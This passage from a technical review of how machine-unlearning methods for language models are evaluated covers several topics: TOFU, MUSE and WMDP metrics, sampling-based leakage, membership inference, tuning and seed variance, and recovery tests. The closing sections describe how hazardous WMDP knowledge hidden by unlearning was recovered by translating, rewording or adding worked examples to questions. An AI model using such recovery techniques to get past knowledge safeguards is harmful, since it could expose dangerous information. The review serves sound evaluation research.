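A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, not that none exists. In the smallest TOFU task, which has 40 forget questions, $D$ can reach about 0.30 before the p-value drops below the conventional 0.05. In the largest task, which has 400, the limit is about 0.10. Because the test also ignores which question produced which ratio, a model that has forgotten too little about one author and too much about another could match the retrained model's overall distribution.

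Another weakness of forget quality is that it relies on a few prewritten reference answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that the score is highly sensitive to which answers the researcher picks. It proposes a replacement called FADE, which samples texts from the unlearned and retrained models and compares how likely those texts are under each. *TILDE* (2026), which applies FADE to image generators, notes that FADE is zero only when the two models produce identical distributions.

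No existing method matched the retrained model on FADE, including those with nearly perfect conventional scores, and many models were further from it after unlearning than before. This is a serious result for data deletion, where the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. It matters less for hazardous knowledge, because a poor FADE score is not in itself evidence of danger. A model that refused every question about virology would be far from any retrained model but would reveal nothing about the subject.

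### A test of twelve scores

Dorna and colleagues tested the scores on models whose knowledge they had controlled. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and TOFU's largest task, in which a model must forget 20 authors.

The researchers first trained 30 models that had the target knowledge and 30 that lacked it. The models with the knowledge learned the facts about the 20 authors from the original questions and answers, from paraphrased answers, or from biographies. The models without it trained on the other 180 authors alone, or on those plus either wrong answers about the 20 or biographies of real celebrities. Within each group, the researchers trained each of the three versions at five learning rates and for two lengths of time. They varied the training so that a score could not succeed just by detecting a format.

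A faithful score should be higher for models with the knowledge. Dorna and colleagues measured this with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. ROUGE's AUC was 0.79, so the model without the knowledge scored higher in roughly a fifth of the 900 possible pairs.

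They then took about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods and put them through two further tests. For each score, they kept only models that had lost no more than 20% of their general usefulness and that the score itself counted as having unlearned the facts. The first test was compression to 4-bit precision, which adds no information. Robustness here is the score before compression divided by the score after it, capped at 1, so a score that jumps after compression gets a low mark. (The paper's text labels before and after the other way round, but its figures make the intended direction clear.)

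The second was a relearning test, one pass through the full forget set, with a retrained model's improvement as the yardstick:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the retrained model's score}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model's score}},\; 1\right)$$

If the unlearned model's score rises twice as much, $R$ is 0.5, and the model probably still had knowledge that its original low score didn't reflect. The robustness and overall columns below are harmonic means, which stay low if any component is low.

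| Score | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE, paraphrased | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
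| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, ZLib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after a jailbreak prompt | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Membership inference, MinK | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Membership inference, LOSS | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, MinK++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

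Extraction strength ranks best, which agrees with another group's earlier comparison of four scores. The truth ratio is the most faithful of the twelve but does badly on relearning. The four membership scores, which are used to guess whether a text was in the training data, mostly separate the two groups of models well, but compressing a model easily changes them. A developer could report that a model had passed a membership test, then compress it for release and find that it no longer passed.

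Even extraction strength scored only 0.68 on relearning, so models could pass it too while still holding some of the knowledge. The faithfulness figures come from ordinary trained models that had not gone through unlearning, and a score that does well on them could still be inaccurate for a model that unlearning has damaged. Dorna and colleagues point out that they tested only one benchmark, and its facts are isolated and recently taught. The twelve scores did not include multiple-choice accuracy, which is the basis for most claims about hazardous knowledge.

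### One answer or many

Most evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step and so always gives the same answer. Deployed chatbots usually sample, choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the forgotten answer, greedy decoding may never show it. Over $k$ independent samples, the chance that it appears at least once is

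$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $k = 50$, this probability is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. With 128 samples, it is about 92%. Fifty samples could come from one determined user asking repeatedly or from 50 ordinary users asking once each.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this into a score, leak@k, defined as the expected value of the most revealing answer among $k$ samples:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

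$S_j$ is the score of sample $j$ under whatever basic measure the researcher chooses, such as entailment or ROUGE. The reported scores average over all possible groups of $k$ from 200 samples per question, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing only $k$ samples. Repeating the measurement 25 times for one model gave standard deviations of at most 0.007.

The table gives the results on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B, using the entailment score and unrestricted sampling. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO and is unrelated to the BLUR benchmark.

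| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.041 |

These scores are averages over questions, and the formula above doesn't work on the first column because some questions leak often and others hardly ever. For NPO, 0.206 would give almost 1 after 128 samples, but the measured value is 0.745.

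An average over single samples would have hidden the leaks on questions that seemed safe under greedy decoding. For NPO, greedy decoding leaked on 19% of the questions, and random sampling leaked in 20.5% of all answers. These rates are close because two changes nearly cancelled out. Questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in about 11% of random samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62%.

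Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the scores partly reflect guessing. The retrained model never saw the facts, yet within 128 attempts it produced an answer that counted as correct for 62% of the TOFU questions. Many of these questions, such as those about an author's genre, have few plausible answers, so a model can guess the right one. NPO scored 0.745, which is 0.12 above the retrained model and suggests that some knowledge remains. BLUR-NPO scored 0.552, below the retrained model, so its score is no evidence of remaining knowledge. On MUSE's news articles, NPO's score rose from 0.23 with one sample to 0.94 with 128, close to the 0.97 of the model before unlearning. Guessing plays some part there too, since the retrained model gave the correct new number of a bus route within 64 samples.

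RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method. It samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds the leaking ones to the forget set, and unlearns again. Its score of 0.041 on TOFU is about a fifteenth of the retrained model's, so the model avoids correct answers that a model that never had the data would sometimes give. That is acceptable if the goal is to withhold information. On MUSE, RULE combined with NPO still reached 0.68 with 128 samples.

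The amount of leakage also depends on top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. At a top-p of 0.2, the TOFU leakage scores hardly changed with more samples, even at a high temperature, which flattens the probabilities. At a top-p of 1.0, which allows every token, the scores rose steeply with more samples. One unlikely token can be enough to start a leak. In a question about the price of a driving test, the first digit of the forgotten answer had a probability of 0.18 once the model had written the pound sign, and later digits reached 0.86. This example is based on only two leaking samples.

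A high leak@k is more dangerous when the user can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A user who asks for computer code can run each attempt to see whether it works, but one who asks 128 times for a stranger's date of birth gets a list of dates with no way to tell which is correct.

### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular example was in a model's training data. To test unlearning, an attacker tries to distinguish examples the model has unlearned from examples it never saw. If the unlearned model is equivalent to one retrained without the unlearned examples, no attacker can do better than chance. Because the test concerns particular records, it suits claims about data deletion but has little bearing on claims about removing hazardous knowledge.

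*Gone but Not Forgotten*, a 2024 paper by Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, reviews the literature and finds that the most common version of the attack trains a simple logistic regression classifier on the model's losses and applies the same rule to every example. Researchers report the result almost exclusively as accuracy or recall, which are both averages. An attacker who can identify 5 of 100 deleted records with certainty and guesses the other 95 at random has an expected accuracy of 52.5%. That score looks like near-perfect privacy, even though the people behind those five records have no privacy.

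Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, compared the common test with one that uses a separate rule for each example. Some examples are naturally easy and have a low loss even in models that never saw them, so a single cut-off misjudges them. The stronger test trains many other models, some that unlearned the example and some that never had it. It then fits a normal distribution to the confidence of each group and calculates

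$$p_{\text{member}} = \frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_0,\sigma_0^2)}$$

where $o$ is the tested model's rescaled confidence on that example, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for the models that unlearned it and the models that never saw it.

For image classifiers, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 models and applied each unlearning method to 40 different forget sets per model. Before unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, the common test's accuracy fell below 55%, while the stronger test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The methods ranked similarly on both tests, so the common test, which takes less compute, may be adequate for comparing methods, even though it understates how much each one leaks.

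The gap was wider for a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on a set that included 100 random strings, 100 invented pieces of personal information and 100 false or adversarial answers, and then unlearned one group at a time. With the stronger test, accuracy stayed above 80% for every group except the random strings. With one of the two methods, the random strings were best hidden after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, the attacker did as well as before unlearning, because the model now assigned the strings such low probabilities that they stood out. Lowering the probability of the forget set, which counts as progress on several other scores, can therefore expose the records someone asked to have deleted.

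Unlearning can also expose other people's data. In the image experiments, the two best methods made more than half of the retained examples that were examined easier to identify, possibly because both methods train further on the retain set. Evaluations that use only the forget set cannot detect this.

Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that even the stronger test is too lenient when researchers apply it to randomly chosen examples, most of which were never at much risk. They picked vulnerable examples instead. For seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text, their attack identified up to 54% of the unlearned sequences while wrongly flagging 1% of those the model had never seen. The detection rate at a low false-alarm rate is a better measure of privacy than average accuracy because it shows how many people an attacker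 could identify with confidence.

Some researchers look for traces of forgotten data inside the model instead of in its outputs. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) tested four unlearning methods on small networks trained on tabular data. All four passed the usual checks of accuracy and membership, but in 10 of 12 conditions the networks' internal representations of the forgotten records differed detectably from those of a retrained model. The differences were small and depended on a choice in the analysis. When the point of comparison was the mean of the retained records instead of the median, one of the statistical tests showed an effect in 3 conditions instead of all 12.

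## Baselines, tuning and repeated runs

Researchers who propose an unlearning method nearly always report that it beats older ones, but that result depends partly on how well they ran the older ones. For example, the learning rate sets the size of each training step. If it is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, the model loses its general ability along with the knowledge being removed. The useful range differs from method to method because some loss functions change the model much more per step than others.

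Researchers learn which settings work for their own unlearning method while developing it. If they then run an older method at its default learning rate, or at the rate that suits their own, the older method may unlearn nothing or may ruin the model, and either result makes the new method look better.

### The same settings for every method

*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how hyperparameters were chosen in eight earlier benchmarks for multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Five of the benchmarks (MMUBench, MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR, UMU-Bench and OFFSIDE) used the same hyperparameters for every method. FIUBench and PEBench used settings chosen for each method, and PULSE listed none. Where a paper did not report its settings, Chew and colleagues used the released code.

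To show how using the same setting for different methods can affect a comparison, they tested RMU against KL Min, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers on the retain set. They scored each method by its average result on retain questions minus its average on forget questions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU won clearly and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 5×10⁻⁵, KL Min won by a wide margin. Someone building a benchmark could have chosen either rate in good faith, and that choice would have determined which method looked better.

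Chew and colleagues then built their own benchmark, GEMMU, from 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Each method trains on five images of a concept and is tested on other images and reworded questions. Some questions show an image, and others name the concept in text. They tuned nine methods separately, picking for each the setting with the largest gap between retain and forget scores on the training examples. They ranked the methods by the same gap on the test examples. The table gives that gap in points, calculated from their published scores.

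| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | −3.8 | −1.5 |
| GradDiff | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| SCRUB | 31.1 | 59.0 |
| IDK (trains "I don't know" answers) | 34.4 | 31.4 |
| KL Min | 34.0 | 0.6 |
| RMU | 17.9 | 31.3 |
| MANU (removes neurons) | 4.2 | 21.6 |
| LLMU | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| NPO | −0.1 | −1.2 |

On GEMMU, GradDiff, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came first on one model and second on the other, Qwen, behind SCRUB. SCRUB is a 2023 method that trains the model to depart from its original answers on the forget set and keep them on the retain set. MANU, published in 2025, had outperformed GradDiff on MLLMU-Bench but came sixth and fifth on GEMMU. Tuning may not explain the whole reversal, because MLLMU-Bench uses invented people and GEMMU uses real ones.

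Even the best-performing methods did a fair amount of damage to retained knowledge or left much of the targeted knowledge in place. With GradDiff, LLaVA's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about retained images fell from 72% to 48%. RMU mostly cut the link between a picture and the model's knowledge of its subject. On Qwen, accuracy on forget questions with a picture fell from 89% to 2%, but when the question named the concept, it fell only from 86% to 84%.

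GradDiff's lead is also partly due to the scoring. GradDiff trains on the retain answers, and the retain test covers the same facts in different words. On LLaVA, its average retain score rose from 56.8 before unlearning to 62.6 afterwards, so it gained points for teaching the model facts as well as for preserving what the model already knew.

On each model, six of the eight learning rates that Chew and colleagues selected were at the edge of the range they tried, so a better value may lie outside it. The clearest case is KL Min, which did well on LLaVA at 5×10⁻⁵. On Qwen, the highest rate they tried was 2×10⁻⁵, and KL Min lowered the forget scores by only about 3% at that rate. Its seventh place on Qwen may be due more to the range than to the method. All the results also come from one seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so the order of closely ranked methods is unreliable.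 On Qwen, for example, IDK placed third, ahead of RMU by less than a tenth of a point, though GradDiff's lead over RMU is far larger.

### Why GradDiff came last on TOFU

Dorna and colleagues also tuned their methods before ranking them, but they got nearly the opposite result. They compared eight methods on TOFU's largest task with Llama-3.2-1B, and SimNPO came first and GradDiff last. They report 27 tuning trials for each method, although the settings they list give 20 combinations for GradDiff and 24 for SimNPO.

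Dorna and colleagues' overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, usefulness and privacy. The usefulness score includes whether the model still writes fluently, and the privacy score measures how closely the model resembles a retrained model under four membership tests. They also published a ranking of the same models without the privacy score.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall | Overall without privacy |
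|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

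When the privacy score is left out, GradDiff moves from last place to first and SimNPO drops to sixth. The harmonic mean of three numbers cannot exceed three times the smallest, so GradDiff's privacy score of 0.003 limited its overall score to about 0.009 and put it last. The paper gives the retrained model 0.58 in both rankings, but recalculating its score without privacy gives 0.47. With that score, the retrained model, which is the ideal result of unlearning, would rank behind six of the eight methods, because the forgetting score keeps rising after a model has forgotten as much as retraining would achieve.

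GEMMU's score also treats accuracy below chance as successful forgetting. On LLaVA, GradDiff got 0% on the multiple-choice forget questions that named the concept, which GEMMU counts as a perfect result, though a model that knew nothing could guess some of them. In Dorna and colleagues' ranking, this kind of behaviour lowers GradDiff's privacy score because it is so unlike a retrained model's. The two studies' findings about what GradDiff does are therefore mostly consistent, but only Dorna and colleagues' ranking penalises it. The penalty makes sense when the goal is to delete someone's records. Resemblance to a retrained model matters much less when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, so GradDiff's last place in that ranking is weak evidence against using it for that purpose.

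The rule for choosing settings sharpened the contrast between GradDiff and SimNPO. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's setting by forgetting and usefulness alone, because a developer would have no retrained model to measure privacy against, but they included privacy in the final score. For GradDiff, this rule tended to select the most aggressive setting that left the model usable, and such settings score poorly once privacy is included. A milder GradDiff run from the same search might have ranked much higher. The rule would also have selected an aggressive SimNPO setting if the search had found one that kept the model useful. The search apparently found none, so SimNPO may have won because its loss limits excessive forgetting, or because the search didn't include stronger settings.

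The data also differ, since TOFU's facts are recent additions to the model and GEMMU's come from pretraining. Chew and colleagues ran NPO with identical settings on both kinds of knowledge. Accuracy on invented people and landmarks collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on real ones declined much more slowly. A gentle method may therefore be enough on TOFU but leave most of the knowledge in place on GEMMU.

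They also offer a proof that forgetting pretrained knowledge has a cost. Suppose the target score must fall by $\gamma$, and moving the parameters by a distance $d$ can lower it by at most $Kd$. The parameters must then move at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that a move of $d$ lowers the score on other knowledge by at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^2 - \varepsilon_0 d$, where $\mu$ sets how fast the damage grows and $\varepsilon_0$ allows for some accidental improvement. If $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough, the loss of other knowledge is at least

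$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0$$

For fine-tuned facts, the parameters from before the fine-tuning are a solution without any loss. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that damage grows with the square of the distance. Chew and colleagues admit that this assumption is strong, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

Baselines with the same name may also be different methods. Dorna and colleagues gave NPO a retain term, while Chew and colleagues describe it without one. In Chew and colleagues' results, NPO damaged retained and forgotten knowledge about equally.

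### Comparing methods at equal usefulness

If one method forgets more and another preserves more, any single ranking depends on how the researcher weighs the two. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, try to avoid the choice by first bringing all methods to about the same level of retention. Their framework, unlearning with control or UWC, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It blends the parameters from before unlearning, $\theta_0$, with those from after it, $\theta_u$:

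$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

"Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods" compares unlearning methods after matching how much they retain. For each method, it blends the weights of the original and unlearned models, where $\alpha$ is the weight given to the unlearned model. It takes the largest $\alpha$ at which the blend keeps a chosen share of the original model's extraction strength on the retain set, then compares how much of the forget set each blend can still reproduce.

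On TOFU's largest task with Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.83 before unlearning. After blending, it was 0.10 for GradDiff, 0.28 for KL Min, 0.37 for NPO and 0.75 for RMU. Wang and colleagues conclude that well-tuned variants of gradient ascent can compete with methods meant to replace them. But the order changed with the smaller model Phi-1.5 on the same task, where NPO scored 0.35 and GradDiff 0.49.

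They also tried ordinary training techniques on KL Min. On the middle-sized task with Llama-2-7B, stopping the training early lowered its forget score from 0.095 to 0.023 and raised its retain score from 0.72 to 0.79. If a team introduced a new loss together with early stopping, but trained the baselines without early stopping, it could easily credit the loss with a gain that came from stopping early.

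UWC also has weaknesses. It tests a blended model, which is not the one a method's designers would release. If a method damages the model badly, UWC mixes the original parameters back in, and these hold the unwanted knowledge. Dorna and colleagues object that UWC relies on extraction strength alone, which measures neither privacy nor how fluently the model answers questions about the material it was meant to forget.

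Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, report each method's whole trade-off curve instead. They ran about 2,400 settings of seven methods on eight benchmark tasks, which took roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors, and summarised each curve by the area under it:

$$A = \int_0^1 U(f)\,df$$

Here $f$ is the amount of forgetting, from 0 for the original model to 1 for the target (a retrained model where one exists, or random guessing on WMDP). $U(f)$ is the largest share of the original model's usefulness that any setting kept while forgetting at least $f$. Neither can exceed 1, so a method gains nothing by forgetting more than the target requires or by improving on the original model through extra training on the retain set. Both of these inflated GradDiff's score on GEMMU.

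Shkabrii and colleagues' own method, PINT, makes the model's internal state before each token less informative about which token comes next. Its average area under the curve was 0.95, against at most 0.90 for the six baselines. This comparison is better supported than most, but the curves use one seed per benchmark, and trying more settings can only raise a curve. Every method got nine runs on one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, the researchers widened each method's range of settings until it covered the whole curve, so the number of settings could differ between methods.

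The result also depends on how forgetting is measured, even when a paper reports the full curve of forgetting against usefulness. When forgetting was measured by questions about MUSE's news articles, no method both matched the retrained model's forgetting and kept more than two thirds of its usefulness. With word-for-word reproduction as the test, PINT matched the retrained model and kept 91% of its usefulness.

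### What tuning costs

Researchers usually excuse weak baselines by saying that tuning takes too much effort. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding a good setting can take up to seven rounds of tuning, and that a new model or dataset can require another six. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between training and testing: as unlearning proceeds, the training loss keeps moving in one direction, while the balance between forgetting and retention improves and then gets worse. Researchers therefore can't tell from the loss when to stop, and have to finish a run and test the model.

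Testing takes much less time than training. On TOFU's largest task with Llama-3.2-1B, one GradDiff run took 10.5 minutes, a full evaluation 2.7 minutes, and a check of extraction strength alone about 3 seconds. Yang and colleagues take advantage of this by blending models they already have instead of training new ones. One procedure starts with the original model and two unlearned ones, then repeatedly narrows the range of mixtures to find the best one. Another averages several finished candidates, giving the better ones more weight and dropping any that make the average worse. They report that blending makes the search for a good model 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient.

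At those speeds, 27 trials of GradDiff take under five hours and 27 of NPO take a little over nine. Shkabrii and colleagues completed a GradDiff run on the same task in 31 seconds with an H200 processor. Computing time is a poor excuse for skipping such trials on the small models that most method papers use, though it is a reasonable one for a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

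The result of even a well-tuned comparison can depend on chance, because both training the original model and unlearning from it involve random choices. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, call the numbers that fix these choices the training seed and the unlearning seed. Researchers commonly repeat the unlearning several times but always start from the same trained model.

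To see what that leaves out, suppose a researcher trains $I$ models and unlearns each of them $J$ times. The score of run $j$ on model $i$ is

$$Z_{ij} = m_i + e_{ij}$$

where $m_i$ is the average score that unlearning would reach from model $i$ over endless repetitions, and $e_{ij}$ is the deviation of one run from that average. Let $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ be the variance of $m_i$ from one trained model to another, and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the average variance of $e_{ij}$. The mean of all the runs is

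$$\bar Z = \frac{1}{I}\sum_i m_i + \frac{1}{IJ}\sum_{i,j} e_{ij}$$

The first term averages $I$ independent values, so its variance is $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}/I$. The second averages $IJ$ deviations, so its variance is $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}/(IJ)$. The two terms are uncorrelated, because the deviations average zero for every trained model, and the variances simply add up:

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar Z) = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

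Repeating the unlearning more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the unlearning runs. If every run starts from the same trained model, the uncertainty that comes from training that model is not reduced at all.

Lanyon and colleagues estimated how much results on image classifiers vary with the training seed and with the unlearning seed, using 75 training seeds with ten unlearning seeds each. For UNSIR, a method that uses generated noise to make a classifier forget a class, the accuracy on forgotten classes had an average training variance of 38.6 and an average unlearning variance of 22.9. Averaging ten unlearning runs from one trained model therefore gives a result with a variance of 38.6 + 22.9/10, or a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. Averaging one run from each of ten trained models reduces the variance to (38.6 + 22.9)/10, or a standard deviation of about 2.5 points.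 With only one trained model, the standard deviation stays above about 6.2 points however many unlearning runs are averaged.

These averages cover cases that differ widely. The training variance for UNSIR had a standard deviation of 48 across classes and datasets, larger than its mean. Other methods hardly varied. Training a classifier on random labels for the forgotten class gave almost identical forget accuracy every time when the target was a whole class, but not when it was a subclass.

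Unlearning methods with no randomness are the most misleading, because repeating them gives the same result, which makes it look exact. SSD, which shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set, should be such a method. Lanyon and colleagues found that the published code averaged gradients before squaring them, so its results depended on how the data was shuffled. After they corrected this, the variance across unlearning runs was zero, but the variance across training runs averaged 455 for forgetting a whole class, a standard deviation of about 21 points. They kept the old hyperparameters, so poor tuning may explain some of that variance.

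Training a model usually costs more than unlearning from it, so some repetition of the cheaper step is worthwhile. For a fixed budget, the best number of unlearning runs per trained model is roughly

$$J^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

where $c_{\text{train}}$ is the cost of training a model and $c_{\text{unlearn}}$ that of unlearning and testing it once. For UNSIR, this comes to about three. To pin down its forget accuracy to a 95% confidence interval two points wide, Lanyon and colleagues estimate that a researcher would need 184 trained models on average. Few people will do that, but a claim that one method beats another by 20 points needs far fewer.

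In a small check on language models, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU with five training seeds and unlearned each model once. Results for gradient ascent and some other methods covered nearly the whole range of both usefulness and forget quality. With one unlearning run per model, nobody can tell how much of that spread came from training, and forget quality is a p-value, which varies widely anyway. Each model took only about ten minutes to train, so using several is practical on TOFU. The organisers of the first NeurIPS unlearning competition had also noted that valid statistics require several trained models, though they mostly used one.

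Nobody can repeat the pretraining in WMDP experiments, but doing so is not always necessary. A developer who wants to know whether one particular model is safe to release needs results only for that model. Training seeds matter for the broader claim that a method works, or works better than another.

Tuning can also inflate a method's score by chance. Suppose 27 settings of UNSIR are equally good, and a researcher tries each once on the same trained model. With an unlearning variance of 22.9, the scores have a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The best of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations from the mean, so the winning setting would look nearly ten points better than it is. If the researcher tunes only the new method, only its score is inflated in this way. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes the inflation.

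### Baselines that nobody runs

In all four of these comparisons, the baselines are other ways of making the model forget. A company that serves a model through an interface can more cheaply filter out hazardous requests before they reach the model, or train the model to refuse them. Most companies already do both, so they need to know how much protection unlearning adds.

Any unlearning method would struggle to beat Thaker and colleagues' keyword filter on TOFU's own questions. Dorna and colleagues exclude methods that work on the prompt, arguing that they become impractical as deletion requests accumulate. That is a good reason when thousands of people may each ask a company to delete their records, but it is much less convincing for hazardous knowledge, where the list of subjects is short and changes slowly.

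The baseline closest to refusal training in these comparisons trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the material it is meant to forget. It placed second and third on GEMMU. But it teaches the model to decline a fixed set of questions, whereas a chatbot's safety training covers harmful requests in general. Łucki and colleagues are among the few who have directly compared unlearning with safety training.

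The right baseline depends on what access the claim assumes attackers have. If they can only query the model, the baseline is the same model with refusal training and a filter instead of unlearning, facing the same attacks with the same budget. If they have the weights, they can run the model without the filter, so the natural baseline is refusal training alone.

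## What recovery tests found

A model that answers wrongly after unlearning may have lost the knowledge (removal), or may still hold it in a form that ordinary questions do not elicit (suppression). Refusal training is suppression by design, because it trains a chatbot not to give answers it could still produce.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take a question that nobody could settle by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if

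$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, but a recovery test can show that it is at least a certain size. Suppose the two answers are equally likely, and a tester who has only the unlearned weights picks the right one with probability $p$ (at least one half). Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

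$$I \;\ge\; 1 - h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A tester who is right 90% of the time has shown that at least 0.53 of the original 1 bit remains. Being right only half the time shows nothing, because a better test might still recover the information. Recovery tests can therefore prove that information was suppressed, but not that it was removed. They don't prove suppression either if the tester supplied the answers along the way, which is a particular worry when the test involves training.

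### Rewording and worked examples

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested what people can do by prompting alone. They applied RMU and LLMU, a version of gradient ascent that penalises drift from the original model on harmless text, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then simplified the wording of the WMDP questions, turned them into verse, translated them, or put five answered questions on another subject before them. Ordinary users do such things without meaning harm, so these tests are relevant to the ordinary-use claim.

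Doshi and Stickland report increases in accuracy of up to 1,750%. The largest was for Llama with LLMU, which went from 1.0% to 17.8% on the cybersecurity questions after they were translated into Farsi. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score that low by failing to name any option, and the researchers had chosen versions that scored under 20%. All of these versions initially answered fewer than half the questions, which makes the percentage increases look dramatic.

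The same method's result on biology is better evidence. Accuracy was 71.0% before unlearning. After unlearning, it was 3.0% when the questions were in English and 37.4% when they were in Hindi. The published figures imply that the model answered about 5% of the questions in English and about 77% in Hindi. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% in English and 49% in Hindi. Translation made the model answer more often, and its answers were well above chance in both languages, so the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning.

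RMU held up better against prompting. On Zephyr, the most effective prompt, which placed five answered law questions before the biology question, raised biology accuracy only from 14.6% to 27.4%. On Llama, neither rewording the questions nor adding worked examples raised accuracy much above chance. But when Doshi and Stickland trained the Llama model further on general web text, it scored 72.0% on biology, slightly more than before unlearning, which shows that it had kept almost all of the knowledge the prompts failed to recover.

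Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, also tried putting answered questions in the prompt. Their benchmark, WMDP++, extends WMDP with several kinds of attack and with safe questions similar to the hazardous ones. For most of the five methods they tested, the examples did not raise accuracy and often lowered it to 25%. The exception was ELM on Zephyr. After a few answered questions from ordinary school and college biology, its accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 26.6% to 55.8%, compared with 65.9% before unlearning. A student could cause this recovery by accident by pasting in old exam questions.

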